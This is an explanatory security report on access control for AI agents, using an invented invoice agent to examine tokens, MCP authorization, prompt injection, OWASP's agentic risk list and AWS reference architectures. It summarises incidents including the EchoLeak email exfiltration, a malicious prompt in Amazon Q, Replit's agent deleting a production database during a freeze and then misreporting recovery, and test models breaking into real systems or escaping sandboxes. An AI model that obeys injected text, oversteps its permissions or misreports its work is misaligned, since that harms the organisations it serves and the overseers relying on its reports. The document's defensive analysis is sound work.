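# Secure Access for AI Agents and Tool-Using Models: Risks, Access Patterns and Their Place in Security Reference Architectures

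## How tool-using models work and what access control means for them

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own it cannot read a mailbox, change a database or pay anyone. Developers let it do these things by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary software such as a database query or a mail client. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output that gives a tool's name and the values to run it with, and the surrounding software carries it out. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it chooses tool calls, reads the results and continues towards a goal. Access control, the practice of deciding who may do what on a computer system, is decades older than these models, but agents introduce a new kind of caller, whose next request nobody wrote in advance.

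The rest of this report uses an invented company to illustrate real mechanisms. The company has an invoice agent for its 40 finance staff. Its 200,000 invoice records are divided equally among them, and each employee may see only their own 5,000. The agent has five tools: read_mail, read_invoice, update_invoice, send_mail and create_payment.

### One request through the invoice agent

Suppose Dana, one of the 40, asks the agent whether the supplier on invoice 48213 has accepted a later due date. If so, the agent should correct the record and write to the supplier to confirm. Ordinary code and the model then alternate in handling the request.

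1. The company's program assembles an input from its standing instructions, Dana's message and a description of each tool with the arguments it accepts. It sends this input to the model. All of this is ordinary code.
2. The model returns a tool call, here read_invoice with the number 48213. The tool and the number are the model's choice. Nothing has happened in the database yet.
3. The program checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, and runs the query. This is code again.
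4. The program adds the result to everything it sent before and sends the whole lot back to the model. Also code.
5. The model returns either another tool call, which takes the program back to step 3, or a final answer. Which of the two is the model's choice.

In Dana's case, the model might next call read_mail to find the supplier's reply, then update_invoice, then send_mail, and finally write her a short answer. With one call per response, that makes four tool calls in total and five requests to the model. The program's code doesn't determine these choices, so the model might just as well read the mail first or treat a vague reply as a yes.

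Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model receives a tool's description and results, but not its code. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process and warns that one response may contain several calls or none. However, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own machines, and a single request can trigger several searches there before the customer's program receives anything. The customer's code therefore cannot inspect each of these calls before it runs.

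In the invoice agent example, the company's program, or the database and mail system behind it, can refuse a request at step 3. The program can also limit the agent at step 1 by leaving a tool out of the list. At step 4, the supplier's email reaches the model as text alongside Dana's instruction. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

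Developers can also set some of a tool call's arguments in code instead of leaving them to the model. OpenAI advises doing this for arguments the program already has. If Dana opened the agent from the page for invoice 48213, the program can supply that number itself. This reduces the number of possible read_invoice calls that would match a real record from 200,000 to one. OpenAI gives this advice to improve reliability, but it is also a decent access control.

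### From chatbot to cooperating agents

People use "AI assistant" for systems that differ a good deal in what they can touch. Dana's request would go differently in each.

| System | What happens | What access control has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Dana pastes in the supplier's mail, the model drafts a reply, and she does the rest herself | What Dana may paste in |
| Model that retrieves documents | Software searches the company's records and adds matching passages to the model's input | Which records the search may return to Dana |
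| Model with tools | The model returns a tool call, code runs it, and Dana sees the result | Which tool, with which arguments, for which employee |
| Single agent | The model goes on choosing calls until it produces a final answer | The same, for every call in a chain that nobody reviewed as a whole |
| Several cooperating agents | One agent reads the mail and passes its findings to a second, which updates records or creates payments | Also whose authority an agent acts on when the request comes from another agent |

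Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes a chatbot's user as the model's hands and counts this manual work as wasted time. It often is, but it is also a security control, because Dana sees every step before she takes it. A company gives up this control when it moves down the table.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar line. It describes an agentic architecture as one that takes instructions, fetches further context in response to them, processes the results and potentially acts. The project excludes plain models and document retrieval. Real products don't always fit this distinction, because a document search can itself be a tool, and a chatbot that is given send_mail can now act, even if it is still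 called a chatbot.

Security teams sort systems in this way because they rarely design controls from scratch. They can start from a security reference architecture, a reusable design that shows which security controls an organisation needs and where they belong. Within it, a capability category groups one kind of system function with its risks and controls. An older edition of the guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a category for agents, *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation of generative AI autonomous agents*. It describes what agents do, lists dangers such as tampering with an agent's prompt templates, and recommends controls and products. The category a team chooses affects which controls it finds. A finance department that files the invoice agent under "chatbot" may well find advice on what the model should not write but none on who may create a payment.

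Searching US federal documents for such guidance now requires two terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal documents have since used "Super Intelligence (SI)". The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. This report uses "AI", as do the technical standards and most of the literature.

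### Principals, tokens and least privilege

An access system assigns permissions to principals, which may be people, programs or agents, and whose names appear in the logs. Dana and her 39 colleagues are principals, and the invoice agent should be one too. The model itself is not a principal, because the database receives requests only from the program that runs the model's calls. If that program connects through a single shared account, the database has one principal instead of 41, and it cannot limit Dana to her 5,000 records because the requests don't identify her.

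Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. Dana authenticates when she signs in. Authorization happens repeatedly after that. When a request for invoice 48213 arrives, the invoice service checks whether that record is among the 5,000 she is allowed to see. If nobody wrote that rule, a correctly authenticated agent can still read 195,000 records that Dana is not allowed to see.

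Dana should give the agent an access token rather than her password. A token is a credential, usually short-lived, that states what its holder may do and at which service. An authorization server issues it after Dana signs in and agrees, and the invoice service checks it when it arrives. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorization server to a passport office and the service to a bouncer. The service can still refuse a request that carries a valid token, just as a bouncer can turn away someone with a valid passport. A token's permissions are called scopes. The scope "invoices:read" allows read_invoice but not update_invoice. Scopes tend to be coarse, though, and this one does not distinguish Dana's 5,000 records from the rest of the 200,000, so the invoice service has to check each record itself.

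The token carries Dana's authority, which the agent uses on her behalf. Delegation means giving an agent some of a user's authority while recording both the user and the agent, often through a procedure called token exchange. Dissanayaka points to a weakness in this arrangement. Dana consents once, when she grants access, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways she never imagined. A valid token can establish that the agent is allowed to update an invoice, but not that Dana wanted it to.

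Least privilege means granting only the permissions that a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. NIST's glossary entry for *least privilege* applies the principle to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", so it covers agents as written. Dana's request needs every tool except create_payment, along with one invoice and one supplier's correspondence, for perhaps a few minutes. An agent with standing access to every record can read 40 times what Dana may see and 200,000 times what she asked about.

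### The Model Context Protocol

Someone has to write the code that connects an agent to each of its tools. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic in 2024, is an open protocol that agents use to discover and call tools offered by servers. It has spread widely, and when the current version came out on 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits.

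Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that Dana uses. It communicates with the model, enforces consent and creates a separate client for the connection to each server. The invoice company might run three servers, one for mail, one for invoices and one for payments. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server can see into another. This helps confidentiality, but it also means that the payment server receives a request to pay a supplier without the email that prompted it, and so has little information for checking whether the payment makes sense.

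A client uses tools mainly through two messages. It sends "tools/list" to fetch the available tools and "tools/call" to run one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to vary the list according to the caller's authorization, so the server can omit create_payment for an agent acting for an employee without payment rights. A client can still call an omitted tool by name, however, and the server has to refuse that call. The specification requires servers to implement proper access controls.

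Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to attach a token to every request and the server to accept only tokens meant for it, so a payment server rejects a token meant for the invoice server. The server returns error 401 if the token is missing or expired, and error 403 if the token is genuine but does not cover the operation. (Error 401 is labelled "Unauthorized", although it usually means that authentication has failed.) Authorization is optional in MCP, so these rules apply only where the developers have switched it on. A company's use of MCP therefore does not show that anything checks who is calling its tools.

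### Why the code does not settle an agent's permissions

Before the agent, the finance department might have had a program that looked up overdue invoices every night and mailed a reminder to each supplier. The data determine which branches of that program run on a given night, but a programmer wrote them all, so an administrator can read the source to see which permissions it needs. Because the code only reads invoices and sends mail, the administrator can withhold permission to create payments without breaking it.

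The corresponding line in the agent's program runs whichever tool the model named. The administrator can learn from the source code only that the agent can call five tools with any arguments they accept. A task of four calls allows 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 sequences of tools, not counting the possible invoices, recipients and amounts. The sequence depends on Dana's wording, the supplier's email and the model, whose behaviour can change when its vendor updates it.

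A database console also runs whatever query someone types, and nobody derives its permissions from its source code. The usual solution is to give the console the rights of the person using it, but this only partly works for an agent. Dana is at the keyboard, but the model wrote the query, and a supplier's email may have influenced it. Her rights are a sensible upper limit for the agent, though they are still far broader than her request needs.

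Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* proposes fixed controls outside the model that limit the tools it can reach, the operations it can perform and the data it can touch. AWS sells such controls, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument holds regardless. An instruction not to create payments is just text in the model's input, and other text can override it, whereas a payment service can refuse the call whatever the model produces. The rules for what to refuse have to come from Dana's rights and the current task, because the agent's code cannot supply them.

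## What can go wrong when a model can act

A payment service can refuse a bad call only if someone has decided beforehand which calls are bad. The agent has only five tools, so they are a good place to start. The company can ask what each tool reads, changes and sends outside. It should also ask whose text each tool brings into the model's input, since whoever wrote that text may influence the next call.

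| Tool | Reads | Changes | Sends outside | Whose text it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_mail | The employee's mailbox | Nothing | Nothing | Anyone who knows the address |
| read_invoice | 5,000 records, or all 200,000 through a shared account | Nothing | Nothing | Suppliers, whose wording appears in the records, and colleagues who add notes |
| update_invoice | A confirmation | Due dates, amounts, bank details | Nothing | Nobody at once, but a later read_invoice returns whatever it wrote |
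| send_mail | A confirmation | The folder of sent mail | Anything in the model's input, to any address | Nobody at once, but replies arrive through read_mail |
| create_payment | A confirmation | The company's bank balance | Money | The payment service |

The read_mail tool lets any stranger who has the email address put text in front of the model, even though it looks like the safest of the five tools because it changes nothing and sends nothing. The employee who makes the request, whoever wrote the tool descriptions, and the operator of any other agent that passes work along can also influence the model without going through a tool's results.

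Reviewing tools one at a time can miss risks that arise when they are combined. The `read_mail` tool lets a stranger's text reach the model, `read_invoice` gives the model access to confidential records, and `send_mail` lets it send those records out. A stranger who can reach the model only by email needs all three tools to cause a leak, so removing any one of them closes that route.

The scope of impact is everything an agent could read, change or send if it used every permission it holds. With a shared account, the invoice agent's scope covers 200,000 records and 40 mailboxes, plus whatever the payment service will pay out. With only Dana's authority, it covers 5,000 records and one mailbox. The company can work out this scope before anyone knows how the agent will fail, and it is the same for an attack as for a mistake. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*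 (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts both as risks. It warns that agents inside an organisation can become insider threats, while agents that face the public meet more untrusted input. The invoice agent has both problems because it works inside the company and reads mail from strangers.

### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the manipulative text. For example, one of Dana's colleagues might try to make the agent ignore its instruction to show him only his own records. If the invoice service itself checks whether he may access each record, tricking the agent gains him nothing. In indirect injection, the manipulative text is in content that the agent retrieves, such as an email, a PDF invoice or a calendar invitation. The attacker then needs no account at the company, and Dana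 may never see the text.

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker enters database commands in a form field, and a careless program passes them on as part of its own command. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, points out that a model's context window (the text it takes in at once) has no equivalent separation. Instructions and data arrive together, so each countermeasure makes a successful injection less likely but does not rule it out.

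The company's program labels the parts of the input, but the model receives the labels in the same sequence as everything else. Developers train models to prioritize the company's instructions over text in a tool result. This helps, but the priority is a learned tendency that no code enforces.

The work itself also blurs the boundary. Dana wants the supplier's email to affect what the agent does, since she asked it to change the due date if the supplier agreed. Ordinary business mail is also full of requests, so a filter that removed every instruction would remove "please send us a fresh copy of the invoice". Some designs restrict what untrusted text can affect even after it has fooled the model, which is more promising than trying to recognise every malicious sentence.

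### Four other mechanisms

A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use legitimate authority that it has and they lack. If the invoice agent connects through a shared account, Dana's colleague can get one of her invoices by asking for it, without injecting or breaking into anything. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a similar scenario. A procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs, which delays detection.

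A model with valid permissions can cause harm through mistaken reasoning, even without an attacker. Suppose the supplier's reply to Dana is "we'll see what we can do", and the model treats this as a yes. It changes the due date and writes to thank the supplier for agreeing. The token is valid and the invoice is Dana's, so every check passes. Access control can confine such a mistake to one invoice, but it can't detect that the date is wrong. The six agencies also describe an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots, which meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose.

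A compromised tool can do harm in two ways. It may do more than the agent asked. *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (Berenstein, 2025) gives the example of an MCP server that impersonates the email service Postmark and secretly copies every message to an attacker, while the model behaves as it should. A tool may also influence the model through its description or results, which the model reads along with everything else. A malicious description on one server can therefore affect calls to another server's tools, even if the model never calls the tool it describes. The agencies note that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they recommend a standard format for descriptions, without promotional language. Companies can also vet tool servers before connecting them.

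Authority can also extend further than anyone intended when one agent passes requests to another. Suppose the company splits its agent in two, so that one reads mail and the other creates payments. Like an MCP payment server, the payment agent never sees the supplier's email behind a request, and the request now comes from a trusted agent. Berenstein describes a finance agent that makes a transfer this way, without checking what the user originally wanted.

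Memory has a similar effect over time. In another of Berenstein's examples, an IT agent keeps its login credentials after installing patches, and a user without administrator rights later gets it to use them to create an account. If the invoice agent kept each employee's token after use, and the tokens stayed valid, it would have access to all 200,000 records once the fortieth employee had used it, even though no one had decided to grant it that access.

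### The OWASP list for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of risks to web applications, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP (2025), and the review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Each risk has a code, from ASI01 to ASI10.

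ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers cases where an attacker's objective replaces the user's. Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of the list, explains in the presentation *Agentic Security* that agents interpret text as intent, so a small planted instruction can redirect an entire plan. The change can be subtle, as in one of Berenstein's examples, where a calendar invitation nudges an agent towards easy approvals. Each approval stays within policy, so a rule that checks them one at a time would not flag any of them.

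ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers harm done with tools that the agent is allowed to use. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language to clean up old items. An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old, delete them and email their contents to an outside address. The free-form argument is a large part of the problem. An update_invoice tool that accepts only an invoice number and a new due date is much harder to misuse in this way than one that accepts a sentence.

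ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers agents that end up with more authority than they should. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token. The token leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task, and an attacker then gets the second agent to expose or delete a private repository. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* attributes the risk to identity systems built for human users, where an agent without its own identity cannot have true least privilege.

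A single email to the invoice company could involve all three risks. The email changes the agent's goal (ASI01), the agent leaks records with send_mail (ASI02), and the leak includes 39 other employees' records because the agent uses a shared account (ASI03). Fixing the account would not stop the leak but would limit it to one employee's records.

The other seven risks vary in how much they matter to this company.

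| Risk | What goes wrong | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or altered tool, prompt or server | A new mail server copies every message to an outsider |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs harmful code | None of the five tools runs code, so this would arise if someone added one that did |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory steers later work | The agent recalls a supplier's "new bank account" weeks after a forged email |
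| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake mail agent tells the payment agent that Dana approved an invoice |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A misread currency produces a batch of wrong payments |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure | A manager approves a payment that the agent has described as verified |
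| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose while appearing normal | The agent marks overdue invoices as paid to reduce the overdue total |

### The six agencies' five groups

The six agencies' May 2026 guidance sorts risks by where they originate in the system. Privilege risks come from excessive permissions and stolen or forged identities, as with the procurement agent. Design and configuration risks come from choices made during setup. In the agencies' scenario, the system checks a customer support agent's permissions once, at startup. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the old "allow" decisions still apply, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

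Behaviour risks include loopholes, deception and unforeseen abilities, along with attacks that exploit the agent's behaviour. The example for this category is an agent that installs security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent may have been too compliant, but this looks more like a privilege problem, because the harm depended on its permission to delete logs for someone outside the privileged IT group. A company that classified the incident as a behaviour risk might try to retrain the agent when it should have removed the permission.

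Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent may accept another's invented output as fact, or agents may pass a vague task back and forth until they exhaust the system's resources. The last group of risks concerns accountability. When several agents contribute to a wrong payment, fragmented logs can make it hard to establish which one caused it. Repeating the request may not help, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

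OWASP's agentic list has no heading for accountability, though a company that can't reconstruct a payment will struggle to correct it or show an auditor what happened. The agencies also pay more attention to ordinary inaccuracy and overloaded systems, which OWASP covers mainly in its separate list for language models. The agencies recommend human approval for important decisions, but they have no heading for the danger described in ASI09, that the agent's own account may mislead the person approving. OWASP also treats poisoned memory and unexpected code execution as distinct risks, whereas the agencies mention memory mainly as one more component an attacker might reach.

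A company can use both, and the agencies recommend OWASP's material for working out possible attacks. But they are stricter about whether to use an agent at all, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider other solutions for repetitive work. An invoice agent that can create payments is hard to fit within that advice, while one that looks up due dates and drafts replies comes much closer.

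### Excessive Agency in the 2026 list

OWASP's older list, for applications built on language models, reached its third edition in August 2026. Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the main causes of Excessive Agency as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The invoice agent would have all three if it had access to create_payment on requests that involve no payment, could read every employee's records, and sent mail that nobody had reviewed.

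Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that for this one OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. OWASP gave the incident data a quarter of the weight and practitioners' votes the rest. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes Excessive Agency as the risk on which the experts and the incident data agree most clearly. Zenity backs the project and has products to sell, but the result is plausible because more applications now have tools to misuse.

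The risk of prompt injection is harder to judge. Infosecurity Magazine reports that incident counts alone would not put it in the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams defend hard against it, so few clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners had overrated the risk. Working demonstrations against widely used products are better evidence than the practitioners' vote.

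Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that restricting agents also restricts their ability to find and repair their own faults, and he would invest in faster feedback instead of more gates and approvals. This makes sense for an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse, such as one that drafts replies for Dana to edit, but with create_payment the feedback may arrive after the money has gone.

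### Four kinds of incident

#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's mail and documents. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the research group Aim Labs extracted data from it without a click from the victim. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack needed only one crafted email and evaded Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into an outsider's email, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send a request out.

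Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that exploited the flaw. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Copilot had the permissions of the user it was helping. This is usually good practice, but it did not protect the data here because that user was entitled to read it. Blocking automatic requests to unapproved outside addresses would have stopped the data from leaving by this route, and keeping strangers' mail out of tasks that search internal files would have stopped the attacker's instructions from reaching Copilot during those tasks. A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected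 it to Gmail. In that attack, the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's company might have had no record of it.

#### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension. In July 2025, an attacker added a malicious prompt to the extension's source code, and Amazon distributed it in version 1.84.0. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reports more than 950,000 installations. The prompt told the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, using tools it legitimately had. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the system that built the extension. A formatting error kept the prompt from running, and AWS released a clean version.

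Access was too broad in two places. The build system's token allowed changes to the source code, and a read-only token would have stopped the attacker at that point. On each programmer's machine, the assistant could use all of the programmer's cloud permissions. A separate account for the assistant that could not delete production resources would have protected them even if the prompt had worked. OWASP cites the case under tool misuse, but it began with an ordinary failure to limit a credential.

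#### The Replit database deletion

In 2025, Replit's agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a live production database with no attacker involved. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Cycode, whose account is second-hand, reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then fabricated data and gave misleading answers about whether recovery was possible. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites the case as an example of a rogue agent, while Cycode discusses it under cascading failures.

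The simplest remedy, which neither label suggests, was to restrict the agent's database permissions. The agent could write to the production database, and the freeze existed only as an instruction. Development work required only credentials for a separate test database. If the agent did need production access at other times, whoever declared the freeze could have withdrawn the agent's write permission until the freeze ended. With either restriction, the database would have rejected the deletion if the agent had still attempted it.

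#### Agents under test that reached real systems

Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July, and its September assessment added the fourth. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's machine. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look and stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

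Four models caused real harm. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, reaching several hundred rows of production data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after failing to abort its task. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations from the first three incidents, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

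In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty test setup. By September it had also found that the models reasoned with bias, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents. Clearer prompts would have been less dependable than a blocked connection, which would have worked the same way for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran parts of the tests with added hints that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

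Isolation is not always an option, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A short list of permitted destinations would have suited that test better than an open connection. Isolation can also fail. In a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models had no open path to the internet, so they exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers therefore also need to monitor the boundary and keep credentials that would be useful elsewhere off the machines inside it.

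## How security reference architectures classify tool use and agents

Most of the controls that would have limited these incidents were ordinary, but a security team that knows them all can still leave one out. A reference architecture helps prevent such omissions by listing the controls for each category of system. The hard part for agents is choosing the category, because publishers classify these systems differently and AWS has changed its own categories within the past year.

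### From four AWS capabilities to six

AWS published its Security Reference Architecture in 2021 as a general design for companies that run their systems on its cloud. The design divides a company's systems among cloud accounts, which are containers with their own permissions, and shows which security services belong in each. Guidance on generative AI was at first a section of this document. In December 2025, AWS cut the main document to the core architecture and moved the generative AI section into a separate guide, alongside guides on subjects such as identity management and perimeter security.

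The older edition covered four capabilities of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. Capability 1 was model inference, or sending a model an input and getting an output. Capability 2 was retrieval, Capability 3 was agents, and Capability 4 was model customization, in which a company trains a model further on its own data.

AWS had no separate heading for tools and covered them under agents, as functions that an agent could call. The access controls were mainly a least-privilege role for the agent and a policy on each function that allowed the agent to call it. AWS also advised customers to restrict who could edit the agent's prompt templates and to scan the functions' code for known vulnerabilities. This advice would limit the invoice agent to its five tools, but it would do less to limit the agent to Dana's 5,000 records, because the agent has the same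 role whichever of the 40 employees is asking.

The current guide, which AWS (2026) published in February, lists six capabilities: model inference (1), model customization (2), retrieval (3), tool integration (4), autonomous agents (5) and end-user applications (6). "Capability 3" used to mean agents and now means retrieval, so an auditor whose checklist cites the number without the edition may check the wrong controls.

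The advice on identity has changed too. AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock*, part of the current guidance, recommends that developers make every agent pass the user's identity to every system it accesses. Each system should limit its response to what that user may see or do. The invoice service would therefore receive Dana's identity with the agent's request and could refuse to return a colleague's record.

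### The controls for tools and for agents

AWS summarises the controls under the two headings as follows. It names one of its own products for most of them, but the functions are not specific to AWS.

| Category | Control | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integration (4) | A central gateway through which agents discover and call tools over MCP | All five tools have one entrance |
| Tool integration (4) | Token checks at the gateway, using the OAuth standard, and managed storage of credentials | The agent presents a token and never handles the mail system's password |
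| Tool integration (4) | Private network paths between applications, tools and the gateway | Nobody can reach the payment tool from the public internet |
| Tool integration (4) | Rate limits and quotas for each identity | An agent acting for Dana cannot read all 5,000 of her invoices in a minute |
| Autonomous agents (5) | A small virtual machine for each session | Data from Dana's session does not leak into a colleague's |
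| Autonomous agents (5) | Encryption of memory, stored tokens and gateway settings with keys that the company manages | Someone who copies the storage cannot read it without the key |
| Autonomous agents (5) | Authentication of the user to the agent, the agent to its tools, and the tools to the systems behind them | The company can trace a payment request back through each step to Dana |
| Autonomous agents (5) | A role with the minimum permissions for each agent | A mail-reading agent has no permission to pay anyone |
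| Autonomous agents (5) | Traces of the agent's activity | An investigator can see which email came before a changed due date |

Separate headings for tool use and agents help because a company can have tools without an agent. Suppose the finance department had started with a simpler assistant, whose model picks one lookup for each question and Dana reads the result. This assistant needs the gateway, token checks, private network and rate limits, but it has no long chain of actions to trace and perhaps no memory to protect. Under the older edition, its developers would have had to read the advice on agents and guess which parts applied.

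The split also suits the way companies divide work. The team that runs the payment service can set up the tool controls once for every agent that calls it. Whoever builds an agent manages its sessions, memory and role. If the procurement department builds a second agent next year, the payment service's existing controls will cover it.

AWS does not separate the two categories cleanly, however. It puts the private connection to the service that runs agents under tool integration, and the encryption of the gateway's settings under agents, so both categories are relevant to anyone building an agent.

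A system that uses several capabilities has to follow the advice for each of them. In the older edition, every capability involves calling a model, so the advice on model inference also applies to the other three. AWS's example is an application that uses a customized model and retrieval, and so has to follow the advice for inference, retrieval and customization. The same reasoning applies to the six capabilities, so a team that stops at the first category matching its system will miss controls.

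### Placing the invoice agent

The company can go through the six capabilities in order and ask whether each applies.

1. **Model inference** applies, because the agent calls a model. The company should filter inputs for prompt attacks, limit the rate of requests and let only the programs that need the model call it.
2. **Model customization** does not apply, because the company uses its vendor's model unchanged. If it trained the model on its 200,000 invoices, it would have to encrypt the training data and run the job on a network without internet access. It would also create a problem that no check in the invoice service could fix, since the model itself might repeat a colleague's records to Dana.
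3. **Retrieval** does not apply yet. The read_invoice tool fetches a record by its number, which is an ordinary tool call. If the company added a searchable index of supplier contracts, it would need to filter the search results by user.
4. **Tool integration** applies, because the model can call five tools.
5. **Autonomous agents** applies, because the model goes on choosing calls until it decides that it has finished.
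6. **End-user applications** applies, because employees use the agent through an internal application. They should sign in through the company's usual identity provider, and the application should keep their sessions apart.

The invoice agent therefore falls under four of the six. The program around the model is also an ordinary application, so ordinary application security applies to it. AWS recommends a web application firewall against attacks such as SQL injection, but warns that it will not stop prompt injection, because the firewall looks for patterns in code and prompt injection uses natural language.

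A part's place in the architecture also affects where it runs. AWS puts models, agents and the gateway in a Generative AI account, and the business application in an Application account. If the invoice database stays in the Application account, an attacker who takes over the agent still has to cross into an account with its own permissions. A company can merge the two accounts if its design requires it, but it then loses this boundary. AWS also recommends separating development, testing and production, which could have protected Replit's database.

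The categories do not distinguish an agent that drafts emails for Dana to approve from one that pays suppliers overnight, since both fall under the same four capabilities. None of the nine controls in the table requires human approval, and "minimum permissions" does not specify whether those permissions include create_payment. AWS therefore refers readers of the guide to a second classification.

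### How freely the agent acts

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from November 2025, distinguishes agency from autonomy. Agency is the range of actions a system is able and permitted to take. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person. Giving the invoice agent create_payment increases its agency, and letting it use update_invoice without asking Dana increases its autonomy. Permissions and boundaries control agency, while oversight controls autonomy.

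AWS combines the two into four scopes, which it illustrates with an assistant that books meetings. The invoice agent could be in any of them.

| Scope | What the system does | Dana's request about invoice 48213 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Reads along a fixed path after a person starts it | The agent finds the invoice and the supplier's reply and tells Dana what they contain |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Makes changes, each after a person approves it | The agent prepares a new due date and an email, and Dana approves both |
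| 3. Supervised agency | Makes changes without approval after a person starts the task | Dana asks, and the agent corrects the record and writes to the supplier |
| 4. Full agency | Starts tasks itself | The agent sees the supplier's email arrive and does all this before Dana asks |

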